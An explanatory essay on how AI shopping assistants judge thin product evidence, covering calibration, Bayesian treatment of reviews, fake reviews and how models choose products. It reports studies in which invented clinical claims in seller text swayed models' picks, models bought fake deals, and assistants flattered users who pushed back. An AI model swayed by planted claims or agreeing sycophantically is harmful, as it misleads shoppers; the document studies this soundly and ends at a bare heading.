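# How AI assistants should express uncertainty in product recommendations based on thin evidence

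## What a product recommendation claims

AI assistants, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions about what to buy. The language model that generates their text often works from web search results. For many products, those results contain only the manufacturer's description, a few shop pages and some customer reviews. Nobody has tested these products independently, which means measuring them by the same method as their rivals and without profiting from their sale. Such evidence, mainly sellers' claims plus few or unreliable reviews, is thin evidence. An assistant that recommends a product on thin evidence has to convey how unsure it is, and it could be unsure about several different things.

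Suppose a shopper with a small carpeted flat and a cat is choosing between two cordless vacuums at about the same price. Vacuum A has 6 customer reviews, all positive, and Vacuum B has 200, of which 180 are positive. No laboratory has tested either. She asks an AI assistant which one to buy, and it answers, "Go for Vacuum A. It runs for 60 minutes on a charge, it's superb on pet hair, and it's the best cordless vacuum for a small flat." She cannot tell from the answer that the assistant's pick, the single product it puts first, rests on six reviews and a manufacturer's page.

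Estimates of how common such requests are depend heavily on what is counted. In the latest figure, from November, 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations in a US panel showed an intent to buy (Southern, 2026, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*). *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots' product advice, gives an older figure, from 2025, of roughly 2% for product and service recommendations. Profound's *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year* reports 19.2% for June 2026, but for the looser category of "commercial intent", and Profound sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers. The categories also differ in odd ways. *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* (Fishkin, 2026) groups looking up a nearby shop's phone number with asking for the best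 laptop under $500.

Shoppers sometimes visit the pages of products that assistants recommend. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Of the answers that named a specific product, 2.07% were followed within a day by a visit to that product's page, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when a shopper opened any product page at the named store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer, while 1.5% viewed one from a matched answer that someone else had received. Iannelli and Ai, who work for a vendor in this market, could see visits but not purchases.

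### Five claims in one answer

The answer about Vacuum A makes five kinds of claim: that A exists and is available to buy, that its stated specifications are correct, that it performs well in use, that it suits this shopper, and that it is better than the alternatives. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

A product recommendation implies that the product exists and is still sold. A language model can get this wrong by inventing a plausible model number or recalling a product that shops stopped selling two years ago. A retailer's current page for the product is almost conclusive evidence, and this is the only claim in a recommendation for which a seller is a fully adequate source.

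An assistant can copy a specification incorrectly, for instance by taking the battery life from another product in the same line. It may also estimate a figure because it has none to copy. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), which sorted Reddit posts about using AI for shopping, includes a category for extracting specifications and describes it as "pulling (or estimating)" them. An estimated runtime looks the same on the screen as a quoted one. Even a correctly copied runtime of 60 minutes can mislead, because the manufacturer may have measured it at the lowest power setting. The assistant is in a much better position to vouch for "the manufacturer states 60 minutes" than for "it runs for 60 minutes".

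"Superb on pet hair" is a claim about performance, so someone has to test it by using the vacuum on a carpet with hair in it. A list of specifications can't settle it. Six owners have used A and all six were satisfied, but nobody has described their floors, and a sample that small is compatible with a wide range of true satisfaction rates. People ask for performance verdicts on even less evidence. One of the Reddit posts in *Generative Engine Optimization* advises sending the AI a product's ingredients and asking for a score from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, which produces a score without anyone trying the product.

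Whether A suits this shopper depends partly on facts about her. A might clean well but be too heavy for her wrist or too loud for her cat. Asking her one question might remove this uncertainty, but more product tests would not. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a user who turned down the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance. That advice could have been unsuitable even if everything the assistant said about the places was true. Recommendations seem to fail often, for this reason or another. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, though rejection is a rough measure of fit because people also turn down suitable products.

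Telling her that a vacuum is suitable also implies that she should buy one now. Tannenbaum examined 67 purchase conversations and found that the assistant offered options, places to buy or a conditional preference in 52 of them. It never advised dropping or postponing the purchase. This is weak evidence about vacuums, because a single AI assistant labelled the conversations and 50 of them concerned lodging, travel or leisure, but it is a reminder that an assistant can also suggest keeping the old one.

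A recommendation can also make a ranking claim, that one product is better than another, overall or for a stated use. This requires evidence about the rivals as well as about A, because everything the assistant says about A could be true and B could still be the better machine. Reviews help less than they seem to, because most owners of one vacuum have never tried the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a real example with phones. Asked which phone has the best camera, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra, and ChatGPT picked the iPhone 17 Pro Max. If "best camera" means one thing, at most one of those answers is right, even though both phones exist, have accurate specifications and take good pictures. "The best" is also a far stronger claim than "better than B". An assistant could reasonably give A a 70% chance of being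 better than B and a much smaller chance of being the best of the forty cordless vacuums on the market.

A single confidence figure for the whole answer therefore means little unless the reader knows which claim it covers. Suppose the assistant would put 0.99 on Vacuum A being on sale, 0.9 on its specifications, 0.85 on its performance, 0.8 on its suitability and 0.6 on its being better than Vacuum B. If these claims were independent, the chance that all five hold would be their product, about 0.36. The true figure is probably higher because the claims are related (a vacuum that performs well is more likely to be better than its rival), but it cannot exceed 0.6, the figure for the least certain claim. An assistant that says it is "90% sure about Vacuum A" may be right about the battery but still badly wrong that A is the better choice.

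### Likelihood, evidence quality and tone

Even for a single claim, "confidence" can mean how likely the claim is to be true, the quality of the evidence (how much there is and how reliable it is), or how firm the answer sounds. People easily switch between these meanings, including when they discuss whether an assistant is "overconfident".

Vacuum A very likely picks up crumbs from a hard floor, with a probability of perhaps 0.97, because nearly every vacuum on the market can. This estimate comes from knowledge of vacuums in general. The evidence about Vacuum A itself is poor, consisting of a sales page and six reviews, and nobody has tested it on crumbs.

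Now suppose a laboratory runs two other vacuums, C and D, over the same carpet twenty times each, and D picks up clearly less dust in every run. The evidence is excellent, and the likelihood that D cleans that carpet better than C is close to zero. If C and D had picked up equal amounts of dust, the evidence would still be good, but the likelihood that D is better would be about 0.5.

An assistant should give a probability of 0.5 that one vacuum is better than another both when a careful test has found no difference and when it knows nothing about either. In the first case, the shopper can stop reading and buy the cheaper one. In the second, a single good test could move the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, so it may be worth looking for one or buying from a shop with generous returns. She can't tell from the probability alone which case she is in, which is the main reason an assistant may need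 to express the quality of the evidence separately.

Tone can vary independently of both. How firmly an assistant says "go for Vacuum A" is a matter of style, which differs between systems: ChatGPT often states a first-person preference and AI Overviews rarely do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search three times each, typically about two hours apart. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the system, the label "best" appeared in some repeats but not others. The displayed sources also changed between repeats, so different search results may explain some of this variation, but it is very unlikely that the evidence about phones and headphones changed that often within a few hours.

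The user's own attitude can also affect the verdict. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of its assistant Claude, Anthropic warns against overconfident verdicts on a one-sided account, such as telling someone that an expensive purchase is "a great investment in yourself". Across all kinds of personal-guidance conversations, Anthropic found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. An objection can contain new information, but a shopper who merely repeats that she likes the look of Vacuum A has given the assistant no reason to think it cleans better.

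### Scoring stated confidence

Of the three meanings, only likelihood can be checked directly against outcomes. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove right. If an assistant makes a hundred claims at 0.7 confidence and about seventy prove right, it is calibrated at that level. The confidence figures can come from verbalized confidence, which the model states in its output as a number or in words, though words must first be converted to numbers.

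Calibration can only be judged over many claims. If the shopper buys A and it disappoints her, 0.7 may still have been the right figure, since three in ten claims made at that level should turn out wrong. Judging calibration also requires knowing how the purchases turned out, which chat logs rarely record. In 49 of Tannenbaum's 67 conversations, the user sent no further message about the purchase, and in the other 18, no user reported buying anything.

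Pooling the five kinds of claim can hide serious miscalibration in one of them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims with 90% confidence, 80 about specifications and 20 about rankings. If 76 of the specification claims and 14 of the ranking claims are right, the total is 90 out of 100 and the assistant looks perfectly calibrated. But only 70% of the ranking claims, which are what the shopper was asking about, are right.

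The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim proves right and 0 if it proves wrong:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A claim stated at 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if wrong and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if right. A claim stated at 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, and it also rewards honesty. If product A has a 0.7 chance of beating product B, an assistant that states 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and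 stating 1.0 raises it to 0.30.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. To calculate it, answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each group are averaged, weighted by group size. Suppose an assistant makes ten ranking claims at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.5, and seven of each ten are right. The first ten were overconfident by 0.2 and the second ten underconfident by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. But the result depends on the grouping. With all twenty claims in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the groups.

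A useless assistant can also have a low ECE. Suppose an assistant's picks turn out better than the runner-up in 60% of comparisons, and it attaches "60% sure" to every pick. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because it always states the base rate, the overall frequency with which its claims prove right. But the shopper sees the same 60% whether the assistant has a decisive laboratory test or six reviews, so the figure cannot help her decide which picks to trust.

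Another assistant might make equally good picks but also be able to tell the strong cases from the weak ones. It says 0.9 for half of its picks and 0.3 for the other half, and it is right 90% and 30% of the time respectively. (The assistant expects a pick at 0.3 to be wrong, which is a good reason to change it, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Its overall accuracy is still 60% and its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the assistant that always says 0.6.

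## What product pages and a few reviews can show

An assistant has to know what its sources can establish to tell its strong picks from its weak ones. Economists sort products by when a buyer can discover their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose qualities a buyer can determine before purchase, from experience goods, whose qualities become clear only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. For instance, someone who pays for a car repair often can't tell whether the car needed it.

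A vacuum cleaner belongs in all of these classes, so it works better here to label each attribute instead of the whole product, as *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economists' work, suggests. Weight is a search attribute. Performance on cat hair is an experience attribute, which the shopper will learn about within a week. Battery life after three years is also an experience attribute, but she will learn about it long after she can return the vacuum. Whether the filter traps fine allergens is a credence attribute, because she could own the vacuum for a decade without finding out.

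An assistant can't inspect or use a vacuum, so it depends on other people's reports for all of these attributes. The seller's stated weight is decent evidence, since any buyer with a scale could expose a false figure. To judge how well the vacuum picks up cat hair, the assistant needs a report from someone who has used it. Even ten thousand owner reviews are nearly useless for judging the filter, because owners don't know how well it works either.

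### What each source can support

A manufacturer's specification sheet is good evidence of weight, dimensions and what comes in the box. It also helps the shopper judge whether a vacuum suits her, since she can compare the stated weight with what her wrist will tolerate. The figures become less useful the more they depend on how someone measured them. A suction figure, for example, depends on where the engineer puts the gauge. If two manufacturers time their batteries at different power settings, a longer stated runtime for A doesn't show that A runs longer than B.

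Marketing claims come from the same company but are much weaker evidence. A manufacturer would print "superb on pet hair" about a good vacuum or a mediocre one, so the phrase should barely change anyone's estimate of performance, though it may still sway a model's choice. Claims specific enough for an outsider to check, such as a named certificate with a number, are an exception.

Customer ratings show that people have bought the product and whether those who chose to write about it were satisfied. The text of a review is often more useful than its stars. A complaint that long hair jams the brush is evidence about how well the product works and whether it suits someone with a long-haired cat. Ratings only weakly support a claim that one product is better than another, especially if they come from different shops. IESE Insight's *Starry right?* warns that overall ratings aren't comparable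 across platforms, partly because people give different overall scores when the form also asks them to rate individual features.

An affiliate "best of" list is probably the most tempting source for an assistant because it already looks like an answer, with ten vacuums in order and one labelled "best for small flats". The site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys, so it may leave out products that pay no commission. The list can still be right, and some of these sites run real tests, but the ranking is only as reliable as the testing behind it. If the writer ranked the vacuums from their specification sheets, the list adds no evidence beyond those sheets.

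Forum posts are anonymous and anecdotal, but some come from people who have owned both vacuums. If an owner replaced A with B and found that B lifts more hair from the same rug, that is direct evidence for a ranking claim, because the conditions were roughly equal. It is still a sample of one, and the seller of B could have written the post. Forums may also be gaining a financial stake in what shoppers buy. According to PYMNTS's *The Review Economy Just Became the Recommendation Economy* (2026), AI now reads store reviews and Reddit threads for shoppers, while Google, Reddit and Yelp compete to be paid when those shoppers buy.

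Independent tests are the best evidence for performance and ranking, and usually the only evidence for credence attributes. Consumer Reports, a user-supported US organization, buys, tests and scores products, and its scores could also serve as an answer key for testing assistants. But a laboratory's overall score reflects its own priorities. The score may give half its weight to hard floors, which this shopper doesn't have, and it can't account for her wrist. The larger problem is that many products are never independently tested.

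### Six out of six against 180 out of 200

Without a test of A or B, an assistant might compare their reviews directly. A has 100% positive reviews and B has 90%, so sorting by the raw average puts A first. It would also rank a vacuum whose only review is positive equal to A.

A product with only a few reviews can easily have a perfect record by chance. If 80% of a vacuum's buyers are satisfied, the chance that six randomly chosen buyers are all satisfied is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Among forty such vacuums with six reviews each, about ten would have a perfect record. An assistant that looks for the highest average rating will tend to recommend one of these lucky products.

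The usual remedy is to start with an expectation about vacuums in general and let each review adjust it. The Beta distribution makes this easy. It is a curve over all the possible satisfaction rates from 0 to 1, and its two parameters behave like counts of positive and negative reviews. Starting with Beta(8,2) is like having already read ten reviews of typical vacuums, eight of them positive, and its mean is 8/10 = 0.8. Statisticians call this starting point the prior. To update it, one adds the product's positive reviews to the first number and its negative reviews to the second:

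- Vacuum A: Beta(8 + 6, 2 + 0) = Beta(14, 2), with mean 14/16 = 0.875
- Vacuum B: Beta(8 + 180, 2 + 20) = Beta(188, 22), with mean 188/210 ≈ 0.895

B is now slightly ahead. The ten imaginary reviews outnumber A's six real ones and pull A's estimate well below 100%, but they hardly change B's, because B has 200 real reviews. A's estimate is also less precise. There is a 90% chance that A's true rate lies between about 0.72 and 0.98, while the 90% range for B is about 0.86 to 0.93.

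The shopper wants to know how likely A is to be the better of the two, which here means having the higher true satisfaction rate. For any fixed rate x, the area under A's curve above x is

P(A > x) = 1 − 15x¹⁴ + 14x¹⁵

B's rate isn't fixed, so x¹⁴ and x¹⁵ have to be averaged over B's curve. For Beta(188,22), the average of xᵏ is the product of k fractions, 188/210 × 189/211 × 190/212 and so on. This gives about 0.2230 for k = 14 and 0.2011 for k = 15, so

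P(A > B) ≈ 1 − 15(0.2230) + 14(0.2011) ≈ 0.47

That is nearly a coin toss, with B slightly favoured. The result depends on the prior, though, and other priors are defensible:

| Prior | Assumption about a typical vacuum | Mean for A | Mean for B | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Every satisfaction rate is equally likely | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.53 |
| Beta(8,2) | 80% satisfied, worth 10 reviews | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.47 |
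| Beta(16,4) | 80% satisfied, worth 20 reviews | 0.846 | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Beta(6,4) | 60% satisfied, worth 10 reviews | 0.750 | 0.886 | 0.09 |

Across the table, B's mean changes by one percentage point and A's by more than twelve. The chance that A is better falls from 0.53 to 0.09, although the reviews are the same throughout. Any figure an assistant gives for A therefore mostly reflects its assumptions about cordless vacuums, which it should base on data about the category where it can.

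In the Beta(1,1) row, A is slightly more likely than B to be the product that satisfies a larger share of its buyers, even though A has the lower mean. This happens because A's curve is lopsided, with most of its area close to 1 and a long tail of poor values. If A is worse than B, it could be much worse, so a shopper who mainly wants to avoid a bad product should choose B even under that prior.

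### What more reviews do not cure

These calculations treat every review as an honest report from a randomly chosen buyer, and having more reviews doesn't make that more accurate. If 1,800 of 2,000 reviews of B were positive, its 90% range would narrow to about 0.89 to 0.91, but the range would still describe only the people who write reviews.

Reviewers can be a very small minority of buyers. The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews* cites a large retailer where 1.5% of buyers left a review, and says reviewers tend to be people who want to brag or moan. This would help explain why ratings often cluster at the high and low ends, with fewer in the middle (He and Bond, 2015).

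If satisfied buyers of B are three times as likely to write a review as dissatisfied ones, B would show 90% positive reviews even if only 75% of its buyers were satisfied. If dissatisfied buyers were three times as likely to write, the same 90% would mean that about 96% were satisfied. Both figures lie well outside the range calculated from the 200 reviews, and more reviews from the same kinds of people would narrow that range without correcting it. The bias matters less for comparing A with B if it affects both equally, but it may not. For example, the seller of A may have emailed a review request only to customers who never contacted support.

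The same star rating can also stand for different levels of quality at different times. Researchers from ZEW Mannheim and Stanford University compared the stars and texts of over five million product reviews. ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* reports that the stars rose over time while the quality described in the texts did not. An average from several years of reviews is therefore hard to compare with one from the past few months.

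Some reviews are fake. Trustpilot, a review website, removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That was 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted. These are the company's own figures for the fakes it caught, so they don't include those it missed, and the increase could reflect better detection as well as more fraud. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 UK government estimate that at least one in ten product reviews on online marketplaces is likely to be fake.

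Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, describes how sellers recruit reviewers, often through Facebook, and give them free products or commissions for five-star reviews, and how specialized websites coordinate similar work by people or bots. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, but it has made no finding against the company.

Fake reviews distort small samples far more than large ones. If 20 of B's positive reviews are fake, 160 of the remaining 180 are positive and its mean falls only from 0.895 to 0.884. If four of A's six are fake, the chance that A is better drops from 0.47 to 0.32. A general rate of one fake in ten is also a poor guide to any single product, because fakes probably cluster. Most sellers may buy no reviews, and a few may buy nearly all of theirs.

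Meng and colleagues tested whether readers can spot reviews written by AI. They took 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more from product descriptions, telling it to vary the length and include occasional typos. The 288 British participants judged all 50 and were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognized 66% of the genuine reviews but only 36% of the generated ones. Their average confidence was 67%, and the more confident participants were no more accurate.

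Seven language models from early 2025 did no better, with accuracies from 36% to 50% and an average confidence of about 86%. They caught only around 9% of the generated reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review genuine and so got half right. Current models may do better, but they may also write more convincing fakes. The test left out evidence that a review platform would have, such as the reviewer's account history or a burst of reviews on one day. Like the participants, an assistant that sees only the text of six reviews lacks this evidence.

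Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. Verification would stop someone from generating a thousand reviews of a vacuum they never bought. It would be less effective against the brokers Osborne describes, because a reviewer who orders the vacuum and gets the money back has still made a real purchase.

Repetition can mislead an assistant without any fraud. Suppose it finds five web pages that give A's runtime as 60 minutes, and all five writers copied the manufacturer's press release. Suppose also that one report of 60 minutes is three times as likely to appear if the vacuum runs that long in ordinary use as if it doesn't. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, raising an even chance to 99.6%. Five copies of one report multiply the odds by 3, raising an even chance to only 75%. An assistant should therefore count how many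 people measured the runtime rather than how many pages mention it. Identical phrasing is a good sign that at most one person measured it.

### Ratings compared with laboratory tests

Even honest reviews from a fair sample of buyers would measure satisfaction, and satisfied owners don't necessarily have the vacuum that cleans best. In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) tested how closely satisfaction matches performance by comparing average Amazon ratings with Consumer Reports scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, air filters and smoke alarms. They chose categories where products differ more in quality than in how well they suit personal taste.

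User ratings agreed poorly with test results. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* reports that the higher-rated of two products performed better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Conversation reports that the figure rose to about 65% when the two ratings differed by more than one star. Low (2016), reposting an Ars Technica article, adds that the correlation was negative in around a third of the categories, so products with better test scores tended to have lower ratings.

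Small samples explain part of this, since agreement was better for products with more ratings, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The data set held 344,157 ratings, an average of about 270 per product. That is more than Vacuum B has, though many products had far fewer. De Langhe and colleagues also found that expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their test scores would predict. Buyers may have been rating the price and brand along with the product, or they may have enjoyed things that the laboratory didn't measure.

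The journal printed three commentaries alongside the study. In *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson (2016) objected that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to estimate quality, that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports, and that the study overstated its conclusions. In *Star Wars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) replied to the commentaries on their study. By their account, Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters, Russell Winer and Peter Fader found the results neither insightful nor important, and Robert Kozinets pointed out that the study covered only a narrow part of consumer experience. They agreed with Kozinets and rejected the other criticisms.

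How much Simonson's objection matters depends on what the shopper is asking. If she wants to know which vacuum she'll be happier with, other owners' satisfaction is relevant in a way that a dust measurement isn't, and a low correlation with laboratory scores isn't a serious problem. If she asks which one removes more cat hair, the objection doesn't help, because she would be relying on ratings in place of a measurement they track badly. De Langhe and his coauthors also found, using data that didn't come from Consumer Reports, that ratings failed to predict resale prices, although he argued that reliable products should keep more of their value.

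Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the finding using the German testing organization Stiftung Warentest, which suggests that the result wasn't peculiar to Consumer Reports. According to TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?*, they compared Stiftung Warentest's results from 2014 to 2017 with Amazon ratings for 1,322 electronic products in 224 categories, including vacuum cleaners. The test winner also had the best average rating in only 69 categories, or 31%. This is still better than chance, since picking at random from about six products per category would have found the winner in roughly 40.

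Köcher and Köcher also found that the agreement weakened the longer a product had been on the market, and they could detect no link for older products. Waiting for more reviews may therefore not solve the problem, since the product ages in the meantime. One possible reason for the weaker agreement is that early reviewers compared the product with rivals that have since been replaced by better ones, and their ratings still count towards the average. If so, an assistant should check how old B's 200 reviews are before treating them as an advantage.

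The 57% figure gives a rough idea of how little the vacuums' reviews can show about cleaning. The prior most favourable to B, Beta(6,4), gives a 0.91 chance that B has the higher satisfaction rate. If the product with more satisfied owners cleans better 57% of the time, the chance that B cleans better is about 0.56 (0.91 × 0.57 + 0.09 × 0.43). With the Beta(8,2) prior, it is 0.50. These estimates are crude because the 57% is an average over many kinds of product and already includes some noise from small samples. But under the Beta(8,2) prior, B's chance would be only 0.53 even if the product with more satisfied owners always cleaned better.

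## How assistants choose and present products

Companies publish too little about their assistants to show whether any of them does this kind of arithmetic with reviews, but their help pages and some outside tests give a rough picture of the steps an assistant takes from a request to a recommendation. At each step, the assistant can lose facts the arithmetic needs, such as how many people reviewed A and who measured its runtime.

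### From request to pick

The assistant starts by working out what the shopper wants. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT uses her question and any context it has stored about her. If she asks for a vacuum and has mentioned her cat before, it may look for models that handle pet hair.

Training already gives the model a good deal of information about vacuums. According to OpenAI, which products appear depends partly on answers the model generates before it considers any new search results, so a shortlist may exist before the assistant reads any pages. This information favours products that people often wrote about before training ended. It also usually comes without a source, so a model can rate a brand highly with no record of whether that rating came from laboratory tests or advertisements.

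A web search adds current pages and product data, some of it directly from sellers. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how merchants send ChatGPT feeds of their products and promotions, which should make prices and availability more accurate. The manufacturer's description of Vacuum A can also reach the answer directly through these feeds, while independent tests have no equivalent feed.

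The assistant then narrows down what it has found. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observed part of this step through OpenAI's API (the interface developers use to access its models), which lists both the pages a search returns and the pages the answer cites. A shopping question returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three. The API doesn't show whether the model used the other 34.

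To compare products, the assistant has to put the facts in the same form. ChatGPT writes simplified titles and descriptions, summarizes reviews, and sets out prices, reviews and features side by side. Most information about evidence quality is probably lost at this step. A table might list vacuum A with a 60-minute runtime and 100% positive reviews, next to vacuum B with 90%. The shopper couldn't tell from the table that the runtime is the manufacturer's figure or that the 100% is based on six reviewers. A written summary can leave out even more, since "owners praise its suction" could describe six owners or six thousand.

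Finally, the assistant writes its answer and may attach a short label such as "Most popular" to a product. OpenAI explains on a help page that the model generates these labels, that they are "not guarantees or verified statements", and that OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews or ratings either. For example, "Budget-friendly" may only mean that reviewers often mention good value. These warnings are sensible, but few shoppers will open that page.

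Even when a model receives the text of reviews, that text may have little effect on its output. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, had models predict how many stars a particular user would give a particular product. Deleting the review texts, or shuffling them so they no longer matched the product, did not consistently make the predictions worse. The models still had the star ratings, and predicting a rating is a different task from recommending a product. But a model that relied on stars in the same way when recommending a vacuum would miss one reviewer's complaint that long hair jams the brush.

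A determined shopper can recover some of what an answer leaves out by checking its citations. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, Gemini's citations covered a median of 39% of the characters in an answer, leaving most of the text without a source. Editorial and product-review sites made up 57% of the domains that ChatGPT displayed and 45% of Gemini's, but only 25% of those in AI Overviews, where forums, shops and manufacturers together made up more than half. These shares are rough because a language model classified the sites and people did not systematically check the results. They are also weak evidence of testing, because not every review site tests what it recommends.

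### Identical listings and small differences

The comparison step is the easiest to test, because experimenters can give a model a finished list of products and change one detail at a time. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) did this mainly with skincare, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in English and Chinese. Each list had ten products of one type, such as moisturizers. One was from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands. All ten had the same price and active ingredients, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The prompt described a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked the model to recommend one product.

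The known brand won all 670 trials, whereas it would have won about one in ten if names made no difference. Smaller runs with USB cables and AA batteries, where Anker and Duracell were the known brands, gave the same result.

Favoring CeraVe is somewhat reasonable, because a familiar name is some evidence of quality. If a moisturizer sold to millions of people were terrible, buyers would probably have noticed. The prompt also required a pick, so a model that gave CeraVe only a slightly better chance than the others would still do best by choosing it every time. We therefore can't tell from the 670 wins how confident the models were, only that they break ties very consistently.

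The preference for the known brand was also easy to overturn. Chu and Hou paired the brand with a single invented rival and gave the rival a small advantage. With identical listings, the rival won about 6% of the trials in the rating test. With a lead of about a tenth of a star, the smallest they tried, it won 64%. If the win rate rises linearly between those two points, the rival would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars. A 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same estimated effect. I would not rely on the exact figures, because Chu and Hou tested nothing between no lead and the smallest one, and the real threshold could be anywhere in that gap.

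The models also differed widely, which the pooled threshold doesn't show. When the unknown brand's rating was a tenth of a star higher, it won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. With Claude, larger leads never raised its share much above 42%, so it didn't win half the trials at any lead tested.

A tenth of a star is a small difference for a product like Vacuum A, whose average would fall by 0.17 stars if one of its six reviewers had given four stars instead of five. Chu and Hou's products had 5,000 reviews each, so a lead of 0.1 was at least unlikely to be luck. Their experiment doesn't show whether the models would discount the same lead if it came from six reviews. The models did favour products with more reviews when everything else was equal, but a model could favour popular products and still give a six-review average as much weight as one based on 5,000.

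In the next experiment, Chu and Hou kept every specification identical and changed only the invented rival's description, using five kinds of sales language. For the strongest, an appeal to authority, they wrote that dermatologists had helped develop the product and cited a "peer-reviewed clinical trial (n=120, p<0.01)" that never took place. Without any added text, the rival won about 4% of the time.

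| Text added to the unknown brand | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented expert and clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Popularity and user praise | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% |
| Comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 13% |
| Scarcity ("limited batches") | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% |
| Warnings about going without | 0% | 25% | 2% | 10% |

The models mostly resisted sales pressure but mostly accepted claims that looked like evidence. To express the effect of an invented trial in stars, Chu and Hou looked up which rating lead had produced the same 73% win rate and arrived at 0.17. By the same method, the trial had the same effect as a 15% price cut or nearly twice as many reviews. The star figure is imprecise because the 95% interval around the 73% runs from 59% to 87%, and no rating lead they tested got the rival above 77%. It is safer to say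 that the invented trial was worth at least about a tenth of a star.

Stronger claims didn't always work better. When the description also mentioned a Stanford laboratory, a journal and an award, the rival's win rate rose to 93% with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with Gemini but fell to 9% with Claude. Combining the clinical claim with user praise also lowered its win rate with Claude, from 55% to 21%. Extravagant claims may count against a product with Claude, but three levels of intensity are too few to establish a pattern.

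A real trial with 120 participants would be good evidence and a sensible reason to choose a product, but the models couldn't check whether the trial existed. An assistant in that position could still choose the rival if it told the shopper that the choice depended on an unverified claim from the seller. Chu and Hou scored which product the models chose, so their figures don't show how often the short explanations included such a warning.

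The effect of the clinical claim also depended on how many brands made it. When one of the nine invented brands made it, the known brand's share of recommendations dropped from 100% to 20%. The share was 55% when three made it and 94% when all nine did. When only some of the invented brands made the claim, those without it won none of 1,414 trials. If this carries over to vacuums, "superb on pet hair" will give no manufacturer an advantage when it appears on every product page, and assistants will choose by brand recognition. A small company with a modest product page will rarely come first.

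It is uncertain whether this result carries over to real assistants. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models have succeeded the other two. Chu and Hou also used only one type of customer per category and tested the sales language only on skincare. Most importantly, they supplied the listings, whereas a real assistant has to find them. In a small test, they added a search step that passed on only the five listings whose text best matched the request. When no rival used the clinical claim, the known brand ranked between eighth and ninth on average and was never among those five, so it never won. When the search passed on all ten listings, it won every time. Commercial search is far more elaborate, but the test shows that the choice of pages can determine the outcome before the assistant compares any products.

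Newer models still differ widely in how easily a seller can fool them. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, but Claude Opus never did.

### What sways a model when sources disagree

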